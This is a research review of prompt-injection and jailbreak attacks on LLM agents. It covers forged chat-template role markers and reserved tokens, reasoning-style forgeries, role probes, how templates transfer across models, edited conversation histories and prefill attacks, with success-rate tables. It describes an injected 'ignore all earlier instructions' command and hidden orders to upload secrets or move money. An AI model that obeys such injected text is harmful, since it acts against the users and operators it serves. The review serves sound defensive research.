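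The content of the forged conversation matters too. In one version, a fake assistant message reported that the tool call had succeeded, and a fake user message then gave the attacker's instruction. Qwen3-8B obeyed the instruction in about 94% of cases with either kind of token. On Llama 3.1, the results for the two kinds still differed by 55 points.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B that tested whether the attack needs reserved tokens. When each marker was split into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets cut it to 0.05%. The paper concludes that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on special tokens.

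Deng and colleagues used only cases in which the full attack succeeded and an ordinary injected instruction failed, so the probability started at almost 100% and could hardly show a moderate loss of influence. Zhan and colleagues applied the same measure to their own cases and got the same result on Qwen3-8B, where the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let the model act and counted successful attacks, the same character-by-character split lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, the probability started lower and fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

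Their version of the measure also can't detect when the model would have made no tool call, because it supplies the opening of the call and then checks which tool the model would name.

Deng and colleagues' result for brackets still holds, because the effect was large enough to show even on their measure. It also agrees with the later finding that the marker's appearance matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B.

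### Text that sounds like reasoning

The argument that style gives text its authority starts with an attack that needs no role markers. Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate role before they answer, and are trained to act on its conclusions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether outside text could gain the same trust by imitating this reasoning. They had another model write a passage that matched the target model's usual reasoning style and concluded that a harmful request was allowed, then added the passage to the user's message.

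Adding forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests raised the average attack success rate across six OpenAI models to 60%. Without it, the models had complied with at most 4% of the requests. The success rate ranged from 17% on the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that gave an absurd reason for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave a plausible one.

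The researchers then had a language model rewrite the passages in ordinary prose with the same argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting could have weakened the passages in other ways, so they also tested smaller changes on gpt-oss-20b. Success fell from 61% to 26% when they turned fragmentary sentences into standard ones, and from 61% to 42% when they replaced only "The user", a phrase typical of the model's reasoning. Replacing that phrase leaves the argument almost intact, so style is the best explanation for the drop.

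Reserved tokens can't explain this result, because the styled and rewritten passages were both ordinary text in the user's message. The result may not extend to every role, because a model's reasoning has a very recognisable style, while Ye and colleagues acknowledge that users don't all write the same way.

### Reading roles from inside the model

Ye and colleagues also looked for signs of this confusion inside the models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For a token t with activations h, their role probe estimates

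P(role | h)

which is the probability that t belongs to each possible role, such as user, tool or reasoning.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to detect content typical of a role instead of the role itself. For example, it might detect questions, which are common in user messages. To prevent this, the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage into each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only from how the role tags affected the activations of the words inside them. The researchers excluded the activations of the tags themselves.

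They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user turn, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

That test covered one conversation on one model. In a larger test, the researchers put 200 conversations into tool turns on each of four open-weight models. The users' messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The researchers conclude that tags and style affect the same internal representation of role, and that style usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

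To test whether these scores predict successful attacks, the researchers made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. Some versions said the command came from the user, some imitated the role markers of other models, and some added irrelevant text. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% in the group where it scored highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for which role the surrounding text claimed.

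This shows that the probe detects something relevant to the attack, but "style" is too narrow a term for it because the cues in this experiment included explicit claims and imitation markers as well as tone. Position also affects the probe's scores. When the researchers moved gpt-oss-20b's real system prompt 100 tokens into a conversation, the probe gave it a system-text score of only about 5%, even though its tags were correct.

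A probe can predict a model's behavior from activations that do little to cause it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1's activations to predict whether it would follow the system or the user when their instructions conflicted, with up to 97% accuracy. For four of these conflicts, they then shifted the activations in the direction that best separated the two outcomes, which raised the rate at which the model followed the system only from 13% to 16%. A different direction, which separated the outcomes less well, raised it to 53%. Ye and colleagues varied the text but didn't alter activations in this way, so their probe results are evidence of a strong association but don't prove that the representation they measured causes the attack to succeed.

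Two later studies had mixed results with such probes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the role probes to detect attacks on a Qwen and a Gemma model. The probes scored from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test measured how closely text in user messages resembled system text, so it doesn't directly repeat the experiment with hidden commands. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that probes could tell whether a passage served as an instruction or as data, scoring about 0.92 on the same scale for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes still worked when the usual link between a passage's purpose and its quotation marks was reversed. So although Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on reserved tokens in the forged-marker tests, it also represents what a passage is for, as well as its format.

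### How far the two explanations conflict

Text that imitates a role can gain authority without reserved tokens, but style alone does not explain that authority. Forged reasoning can work without reserved tokens, as can the plain-word attack, which succeeds on Llama 3.1 about half the time. However, encoding the same characters differently cuts attack success on that model from 98.2% to 39.7%, even though the style is unchanged.

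The results themselves conflict much less, because the two teams tested different things. Zhan and colleagues tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, and counted calls to an attacker's tool. Ye and colleagues ran their main attacks on OpenAI models and checked for harmful answers and attempts to upload secrets. They used their probes on gpt-oss, Nemotron and a different Qwen3 model. Zhan's team changed the encoding of the markers but not the style of the instruction. Ye's team changed the style and the surrounding text but never compared two encodings of the same marker. Neither team ran role probes on prompts that differ only in their tokens, which would directly test the two explanations against each other.

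Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, come closest to comparing the effects of content and structure. They asked models whether a passage had come from a tool, and tried to mislead them in two ways. In one test they pasted several real messages into a single message, so that the content suggested the wrong role. In the other they put imitation markers around random web text, so that only the structure was misleading. Content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than structure did. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but often by fake structure. The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they don't establish a fixed ranking of cues for each model.

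The researchers also show mathematically how a model could learn the wrong cue. They design a very small transformer that decides whether the last message came from the user or a tool. In simplified form, its score is

score = (1 − w) × content + w × label

Here "content" measures how much the words resemble a user's or a tool's, "label" is the role name that follows a marker, and w sets how much the label counts. η sets how much an imitation marker counts compared with a real one. Different values of w and η give three rules, which make the following decisions when the content gives a clear enough signal.

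| Rule | Normal conversation | Imitated content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Trust any marker | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Trust only reserved markers | correct | correct | correct | correct |

In normal conversations, all three rules give the right answer. If the training data contains no imitation markers, changing η has no effect, so training doesn't teach the model to ignore them. This proves that a transformer could follow any of these rules, but it doesn't prove that large models follow one exactly. It does explain why models trained on similar conversations might come to rely on different cues.

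A fine-tuning experiment also gives direct evidence that the cues are separate. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. Each learned to handle its own kind of attack perfectly, but the copy trained on content still failed every time against imitations of Qwen's own markers, and the copy trained on markers still failed every time against misleading content.

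The last rule in the table is safe only if the server keeps reserved tokens out of untrusted text. Llama 3.1 seems to follow this rule fairly closely, since forged markers help the attacker only when they become reserved tokens. In the tests with reserved tokens, the server let those tokens into untrusted text, so the rule was no longer safe. The rule also protects only against impersonation. A model may still obey an instruction that it correctly attributes to a tool, which could explain some of the success of attacks written in plain words.

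Attacks on leading closed models can succeed without reserved tokens by convincingly imitating both content and markers. In Edelman and colleagues' tool-use test, such attacks succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers report that the forged markers reached the models as ordinary text, although people outside these companies can't inspect the tokens a hosted model receives.

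The test was designed to favour impersonation. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the user's, so most didn't look suspicious, and the attacker could insert text with no characters escaped. With AgentDojo's default format for tool output, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. But in a different format that escaped quotes and line breaks, Claude Opus 5 carried out the injected tasks 84% as often as it did when the user asked for them.

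### What the server can withhold

If the bank runs Llama 3.1 on its own server, it can encode every tool result so that no forged marker becomes a reserved token. In the direct-harm test, this cuts the forged block's success rate from 98.2% to 39.7%. An attacker who expected this could use plain words instead and succeed 51.6% of the time, so the real benefit is closer to 47 percentage points than 58. The benefit shrinks further if the attacker searches for ordinary tokens that work like the markers. A common tokenizer setting for this defense also misses some tool markers. On Qwen3-8B, the same change would achieve little unless the bank also turned off the model's reasoning.

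The server can't withhold style in the same way. An invoice doesn't need a working turn marker, so the bank loses nothing by disabling one. But a real invoice may well contain a request for payment, in words that a customer could also use. Removing everything that sounds like a customer's request would remove information the assistant needs. Rewriting the text in a neutral style might weaken forged reasoning, but it would leave a request to transfer money intact.

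The server can identify which text came from the invoice, however persuasive that text is. It can therefore restrict what the assistant may do after reading the invoice, without relying on the model to determine the text's source.

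## Do attacks built on one model's template work on others?

An attacker who hides an instruction in a supplier's invoice usually doesn't know which model the bank's assistant runs on, but forged role markers have to imitate a particular template. If those markers also work on models that use other templates, the attacker can send the same invoice to every bank. Otherwise, the attacker needs inside knowledge or a lucky guess to choose the right template.

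*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested forged markers from seven templates on nine models. The markers usually worked best on the model whose template they copied. On other models, they ranged from nearly as effective to less effective than using no markers.

### What a model's own template adds

In these experiments, the attacker controls the text of one tool result but can't see the user's request or the system prompt. In the plain version of the attack, the attacker writes a line telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions, then adds their own instruction. The template version has the same words, but the first line is in a forged system message and the instruction is in a forged user message, so any difference in success comes from the template markers and the roles they indicate.

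On AgentDojo, the plain version of the attack succeeded against six open-weight models 5.18% of the time on average, and imitating the target's own template raised that to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%, but the gain varied a lot by model. Success against GLM-4.5 rose from 0% to 57.3%, while success against Grok-2 rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template is too weak to make injected text seem authoritative, since it marks roles with a separator and ordinary words such as "Human:". That can't be the whole explanation, because imitating the same template raised success against Grok-2 on AgentDojo from 6.1% to 19.3%.

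The researchers also replaced the direct command with an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why the instruction is necessary and the assistant agrees to carry it out. They tested it both with the target model's markers and with plain labels such as "User:". The table shows average success rates in percent for the six models.

| Injected text | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
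| Command, plain text | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Command, target's own markers | 32.1 | 45.9 |
| Invented conversation, plain labels | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Invented conversation, target's own markers | 39.0 | 52.3 |

On AgentDojo, adding the markers to the command raised its average success rate by about 27 percentage points, and using the conversation without markers raised it by about 15. On InjecAgent, the conversation lowered the success rate unless it had markers. One exception to these averages was Qwen3 on AgentDojo, where the conversation with plain labels succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the command in Qwen3's own template.

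### Seven templates against nine models

For the transfer test, the researchers kept the command version and wrapped it in each of seven templates, those of the six open models plus Gemma 3's. They also tested three closed models whose templates aren't public, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives InjecAgent success rates in percent, with a row for each target model and a column for each template. Bold marks a model's own template.

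| Target | Plain text | Qwen3 | gpt-oss | Llama 4 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi-K2 | Grok-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.6 | **39.4** | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 35.8 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss | 0.2 | 0.1 | **14.1** | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 | 50.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | **79.3** | 14.0 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 40.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **57.2** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6 | 53.7 | 13.9 | 40.4 | 9.7 | **67.3** | 14.7 | 24.2 |
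| Grok-2 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 6.1 | **16.6** | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 22.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Grok-3 | 2.3 | 29.8 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 27.4 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 20.2 |

Attacks rarely transfer to the open models. Of the table's 35 pairings of an open model with another model's template, only 5 raised attack success by more than one percentage point over plain text, and 17 lowered it by more than a point.

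Attacks transfer most clearly between Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Against Kimi-K2, plain text succeeded 15.6% of the time, Qwen3's template 53.7%, and Kimi-K2's own template 67.3%, so Qwen3's template achieved about three quarters of the gain over plain text that Kimi-K2's own did. In the other direction, Kimi-K2's template achieved nearly nine tenths of the gain. The two formats open turns differently but end them with the same marker, which comes from ChatML. A block forged for Qwen3 therefore contains a marker that also ends a turn in Kimi-K2, which means the attack partly reuses a shared component. The shared marker can't explain all of the transfer, because Llama 4's template has no marker in common with Kimi-K2's and still raised success against Kimi-K2 to 40.4%.

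On GLM-4.5, by contrast, no other model's template succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for its own. This fits Zhan and colleagues' September 2026 finding that forged markers lost most of their effect on GLM-4.5 unless they arrived as reserved tokens. Another model family's markers would normally reach GLM-4.5 as ordinary text, but Chang's team used hosted services and couldn't check which tokens the models received.

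A plain-text command worked against Llama 4 half the time, but wrapping it in another model's template markers lowered the success rate in every case, to between 14.0% and 40.5%. Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect on the older Llama 3.1 with markers encoded as ordinary text. Unfamiliar markers may make an instruction look more like stray data.

Attacks using Qwen3's template average 17.8% success on the other five open models, hardly more than the 16.5% for plain text, and success against Kimi-K2 accounts for most of that 17.8%. The published average of 21.4%, which makes Qwen3's template appear to transfer best, includes Qwen3 itself.

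Foreign templates helped attackers more on AgentDojo, where 19 of 34 foreign pairings raised success on open models by more than a percentage point and 7 lowered it by more than a point. Qwen3's template averaged 9.2% attack success on the other five open models, compared with 2.7% for plain text. Even Llama 4 became easier to attack with foreign templates, although its rate rose only from 1.0% to at most 11.6%. Llama 4 completed only 22.8% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, so some injections may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out.

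Attacks transferred more easily to the closed models. On InjecAgent, using Qwen3's template raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o, from 2.3% to 29.8% on Grok-3 and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains on AgentDojo were similar for GPT-4o and Grok-3, but the rate on Gemini rose only from 8.2% to 10.1%, which is within the margin of error.

### How well template similarity predicts transfer

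Chang and colleagues argue that a template transfers better the more it resembles the target's own. To measure resemblance, they joined each template's role markers into one string and ran it through a model. They averaged the vectors that the model's last layer computed for the tokens and scaled the result to length 1. In symbols, for a template T with L tokens and last-layer vectors h₁ to h_L,

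e(T) = mean(h₁, …, h_L) / ‖mean(h₁, …, h_L)‖

similarity(T, T′) = e(T) · e(T′)

A similarity of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction. The measure depends on which model processes the templates, so the researchers used a model from each target's family. They chose models smaller than the targets to save computing power.

Chang and colleagues compared template similarity with attack success for Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, using five templates from other models against each. In their plot, success on AgentDojo rises with similarity for all three targets, but steeply only for Qwen3. The next table lists the templates used against Qwen3, from most to least similar, with success rates in percent.

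| Template | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| gpt-oss | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Grok-2 | 19.2 | 3.1 |
| *Plain text* | *17.5* | *8.6* |

On AgentDojo, ranking the templates by attack success gives almost the same order as ranking them by similarity to the target's template. On InjecAgent, Kimi-K2's template works and the other four do about equally badly. A simpler rule, that a template works if it shares a marker with the target's, would fit the InjecAgent results just as well.

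In another experiment, the researchers rewrote each target's own template with look-alike Unicode characters. This made it less similar to the original than any foreign template was, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to about the level of plain text. On gpt-oss, for example, it fell from 51.4% to 0.3%. The result is consistent with the similarity theory, but Zhan and colleagues point out that the substitution changes both the characters and the tokens, so it's unclear which change lowered the success rate.

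Based on 15 pairings and one steep trend, similarity is a reasonable clue to which template an attacker would try first, but it is too weak to predict how often the attack will succeed.

### Do closed models have similar templates?

Because open templates worked on closed models, Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models have hidden templates much like the public ones. They propose treating a high success rate as a sign that the forged template resembles the real one. But a model could also learn what popular templates mean from documentation, code and saved conversations on the web, without ever having used those templates.

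Results are mixed on whether attacks succeed because their template resembles the target's hidden one. If they do, a company's open template should work especially well on its closed models. This was true on AgentDojo, where the most effective templates were those of OpenAI's gpt-oss against GPT-4o (40.1%), xAI's Grok-2 against Grok-3 (37.0%) and Google's Gemma 3 against Gemini (10.3%), though Gemma 3's lead was narrow and its success rate was barely above that of plain text. On InjecAgent, however, the family template never came first. Qwen3's did better on GPT-4o and Gemini, and Gemma 3's succeeded against Grok-3 50.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% for Grok-2's, even though xAI is unlikely to have based its format on Google's.

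In OpenAI's case, the timing of the gpt-oss format makes resemblance the likelier explanation. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, over a year before gpt-oss, so it probably didn't learn that exact format from public documentation. An example in OpenAI's Model Spec from the same month had similar extra markers, which suggests that the company was already using something like the format internally.

The ChatML results are harder to interpret. OpenAI invented the format, so GPT-4o could have learned its markers from OpenAI's own training data or from the web. For Grok-3 and Gemini, web exposure seems the more natural explanation. But exposure alone can't be enough, since GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss were surely exposed to plenty of ChatML too, and attacks using Qwen3's template succeeded against them at most 0.2% of the time on InjecAgent.

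Later evidence shows that a model can react to markers that have no special status in its API. *Agent Against Agent* (August 2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, reports that forged chat turns worked on GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano even though the markers weren't real control tokens for those models. The study suggests that the models recognise the pattern as a new user turn, which is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer roles from the way text is written.

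The evidence suggests that GPT-4o's template resembles others in its family, but it doesn't settle the question for the other closed models. An attack's success is a poor way to identify a hidden template, because a template can work on a model whose own template isn't closely similar. Among the open models, Llama 4's template worked on Kimi-K2, but Kimi-K2's template did worse than plain text against Llama 4.

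### When the attacker doesn't know the model

An attacker who can't identify the target model can combine several templates. Chang and colleagues put the markers of all six open models around a single instruction and tested it on Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, using five random orderings. On AgentDojo, the mixture succeeded more often than plain text against all three models. It also gave steadier results than picking one template at random, which worked well only when the pick was right. The success rate changed little as the number of templates grew from two to six.

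The mixture always contained the target's own markers, so its success shows that a model can still respond to those markers when they are surrounded by other models' markers. It doesn't show that attacks transfer between formats. The mixture may still be enough for an attacker, since the most widely used open models have public templates that an attacker can include. A bank couldn't rely on keeping its choice of model secret for protection.

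In February 2026, Deng and colleagues reported higher success on closed models. Their forged templates succeeded 79.76% of the time on AgentDojo across seven closed-source agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had adapted these templates using feedback from models, so the figure is better evidence of how vulnerable the agents are to a determined attacker than of whether an unchanged template transfers.

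In a comparison closer to a transfer test, they used the published templates of Qwen3, gpt-oss and Gemma 3 unchanged against the closed Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The average success rate was 54.09%, compared with 39.86% for an injection that relied on wording. In AgentDojo's office tasks, Qwen3's open template raised success against the closed Qwen3-Max from 24.68% to 53.25%. These results support the idea that companies reuse formats within a model family.

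Their version of ChatInject, however, averaged only 38.46%, slightly below the wording-based attack. Chang's team had found that templates worked much better than plain text, but the two teams used different models, wording and baselines. How much forged markers seem to add depends heavily on how well the plain-text attack works.

Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found over 70 flaws, which the vendors confirmed. Some flaws caused agents to run an attacker's commands or leak private data. In one case, a comment on a public web page led to control of a cloud desktop at Alibaba. Forged templates are therefore a threat to real products. The field results don't include a plain-text comparison, so some of these agents might have obeyed a well-worded instruction without any template markers.

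### Transfer that doesn't depend on the format

Attacks also transfer between models for reasons unrelated to templates. One example is the optimized suffix, a string that a program adjusts repeatedly until adding it to a harmful request makes a model comply. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025) found that such suffixes transferred unevenly among four models. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. A suffix sits inside the user's message and contains no forged turn, so the chat format can't explain why it transfers.

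Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general cause in June 2025. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play and encoded text, to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each prompt they sampled ten answers and had a judge model score how harmful and helpful each one was, from 0 to 1. They then defined

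strength on the source model = average of the ten scores

success on the target model = highest of the ten scores

One study compared pairs of models by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and finding, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. Greater overlap between the two models' lists meant greater similarity. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one reliably predicted its success on the other. For less similar pairs, the results varied.

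Models in the same family usually share a template and much of their training, so the comparison alone can't rule out the format as the cause. The researchers therefore also increased the similarity between models directly, by training one model on another family's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and none of its answers to harmful ones. Training Qwen2.5-14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B raised the similarity between the two from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated, and the same happened in two other pairs. This is good evidence that similar training can make attacks transfer even between families with different templates.

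Persuasive wording transfers too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack generally had to trigger a harmful action and hide it from the user. The most widely effective group was 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. They worked on 9 models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. These attacks relied on a story about who was in charge, though they also imitated a control interface.

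The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. The suffix attacks showed a similar one-way pattern, which suggests that the target's general resistance matters more than whether its format matches the source's. But only 44 of the attacks had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and competitors could copy tricks from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

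In the rerun, attacks with fake syntax and delimiters and those with fake user and assistant messages were still among the three types that transferred best, at around 30%. But attempts used four strategies on average, so an attack with fake messages might have succeeded because of the story it included.

### Results on models from 2026

The closed models tested in *ChatInject* date from 2024 and 2025. Most available results for models released in 2026 measure prompt injection in general and don't compare templates. In May 2026, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reported attack success rates of 58.1% on GPT-5.4 and 9.5% on Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own company's agent software. In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported 41.9% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In November, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in documents used for compliance checks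 and reported 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% on the much older Qwen2.5-7B.

Newer models can also be much more resistant than older ones from the same company. *Divide and Inject* (September 2026) split an injected instruction into fragments that the agent had to put back together. In Slack tasks, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time on GPT-4.1, 37.0% on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-5.6-Luna, but in email tasks it succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna 37.0% of the time.

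These gaps between models are as large as most of the template effects in ChatInject, so we can't assume that old transfer rates hold for current models. Forged turns still worked in Edelman and colleagues' 2026 attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, but those attacks combined format with wording, so they don't measure how well a borrowed template would work on its own.

### How to isolate the format's share

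A comparison of raw success rates mixes three things: how easy the target is to attack, how effective the template is in general, and whether the two match. Testing two models with both of their templates separates out the match. If S(A, b) is the success rate against model A with model B's template, then

match effect = ½ × [S(A, a) − S(A, b) + S(B, b) − S(B, a)]

If a model is easy to attack, both of its terms rise equally, so the formula cancels out that weakness. It also cancels out any general strength of a template. In the InjecAgent table, the effect of having the right template is small for Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, at 8.6 points, and large for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, at 46.6 points.

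Even this doesn't explain why a match helps, because the models also differ in training data and tokenizer. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, using a different template for each copy. Researchers could then attack both copies with both templates. To test the effect of web exposure, they could train more copies with documents about the other template either included or removed. If exposure makes foreign markers work, the markers should work only on the copies trained with those documents.

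To control for the attack text, the experiment would need to test the same wording of each instruction without markers, with the target model's markers, with another model's markers and with invented ones. When Zhan and colleagues replaced real markers with invented ones of the same length on five open models, attack success fell by 31 to 55 points, so looking like a marker isn't enough to explain the effect of real ones. The experiment should also include a persuasive version of each instruction, since ChatInject's results show that wording and markers can strengthen each other.

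Finally, researchers would have to record the tokens that reach the model. Only the provider can do this for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so researchers would need its cooperation to answer the question fully for those models.

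## What can a caller do by filling in the fields as designed?

The caller sets the role of every message in a chat API request, including messages presented as the assistant's earlier replies. The caller therefore doesn't have to imitate another role, unlike an attacker who hides text in an invoice.

Most chat APIs can work statelessly, meaning that the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests. When the bank's customer asks a fourth question, the bank's software resends the first three questions and answers along with it. The model has no memory to compare them with. If the bank had changed one of those answers, the altered answer would reach the model between the same genuine markers as one the model had written.

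A developer can have good reasons to edit the history. The bank might summarise a long conversation to save money, delete an account number that a customer pasted by mistake or add sample answers for the model to imitate. The customer shouldn't be able to edit the history and normally can't. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) explains that someone typing into a web page can put a false history only inside their own message, by imitating role markers. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) points out that anyone with API access can set the assistant's earlier replies directly. They can also write the system prompt.

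An application can accidentally give its users this power. If the bank's app kept the conversation on the customer's phone and the bank forwarded whatever the phone sent, a customer could insert a reply in which the assistant confirms their identity. The bank can prevent this with any model by keeping the conversation on its own server. The model's provider has a harder problem, because an attacker can open an API account and become the developer. Most research on these weaknesses concerns jailbreaks by such callers.

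### Altering the template or starting the reply

At the AAAI conference in 2025, Jiang and colleagues presented ChatBug, a study of two such jailbreaks on eight models that are now old. The first removes or replaces the template's role markers. The second is prefill, in which the caller writes the opening of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. A normal prompt ends with r₂, the label that opens the assistant's turn, and prefill adds an opening s:

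x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request at the start of its reply, but a refusal is much less likely once the reply has begun to comply.

The researchers sent each model 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that a moderator model judged harmful. The fixed opening was a short phrase of agreement, and an uncensored model wrote the tailored openings for each request.

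| Model | Plain request | No markers | Fixed opening | Tailored openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 40.4 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Mistral | 22.9 | 55.6 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 84.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 66.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1 | – | 83.5 | 91.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | – | 8.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | – | 24.2 | 48.1 |

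Llama 3 refused every plain request but answered half of them when the template's markers were missing, so its safety training depended partly on the template. Another template also worked, since Llama 3 gave a harmful answer to only 0.2% of requests when the researchers used ChatML's markers instead. Vicuna was less consistent and gave harmful answers to 37.9% of requests with ChatML.

The missing figures are for Gemini and Claude, whose APIs made the attack impossible because callers couldn't alter the template. The researchers could test GPT-3.5 because they reached it through Azure, which then still accepted raw ChatML. Hiding the template behind a message list therefore prevents this attack, but callers can still use prefill if the server accepts an unfinished assistant message at the end of the list.

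Jiang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning Vicuna on examples of both attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the fixed opening succeeded 1.9% of the time and omitting the markers never worked. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation marked out of 10, fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which the researchers consider a significant drop. Two lighter defenses lowered the score by similar amounts but gave less protection. With a safety reminder in the system prompt, the score fell to 6.07 and the fixed opening still worked 63.3% of the time. With a method that steers the choice of tokens away from unsafe answers, the figures were 5.93 and 90.0%. However, the training and test examples came from the same two attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model would resist a new kind of opening.

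### Prefill on newer open-weight models

Two years of further safety training haven't removed the problem. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models with 23 kinds of opening. They wrote five versions of each kind for each of 179 harmful requests, which mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attempt counted as a success only if two judge models both rated the answer as strong help with the request. They also sent each request 115 times without prefill, so that attackers with and without prefill had the same number of tries.

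On the large recent models in the main comparison, the best single kind of opening usually succeeded for between 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) and more than 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss). An attacker who tried all 23 kinds succeeded for nearly every request on nearly every model. Not all of this success is due to prefill, since DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts without it, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most of them.

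Larger models weren't generally more resistant than smaller ones in the same family. Two reasoning models were more resistant. Attacks on the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next succeeded for 75% of requests when the attacker could try every available attack. On the larger gpt-oss model, openings placed in its reasoning worked for only 25% of requests, but success rose to at least 99% when the researchers made it skip its reasoning and go straight to the final answer. An opening tailored to gpt-oss's way of reasoning reached 92.2%, consistent with the evidence from forged reasoning that models trust text in their own style.

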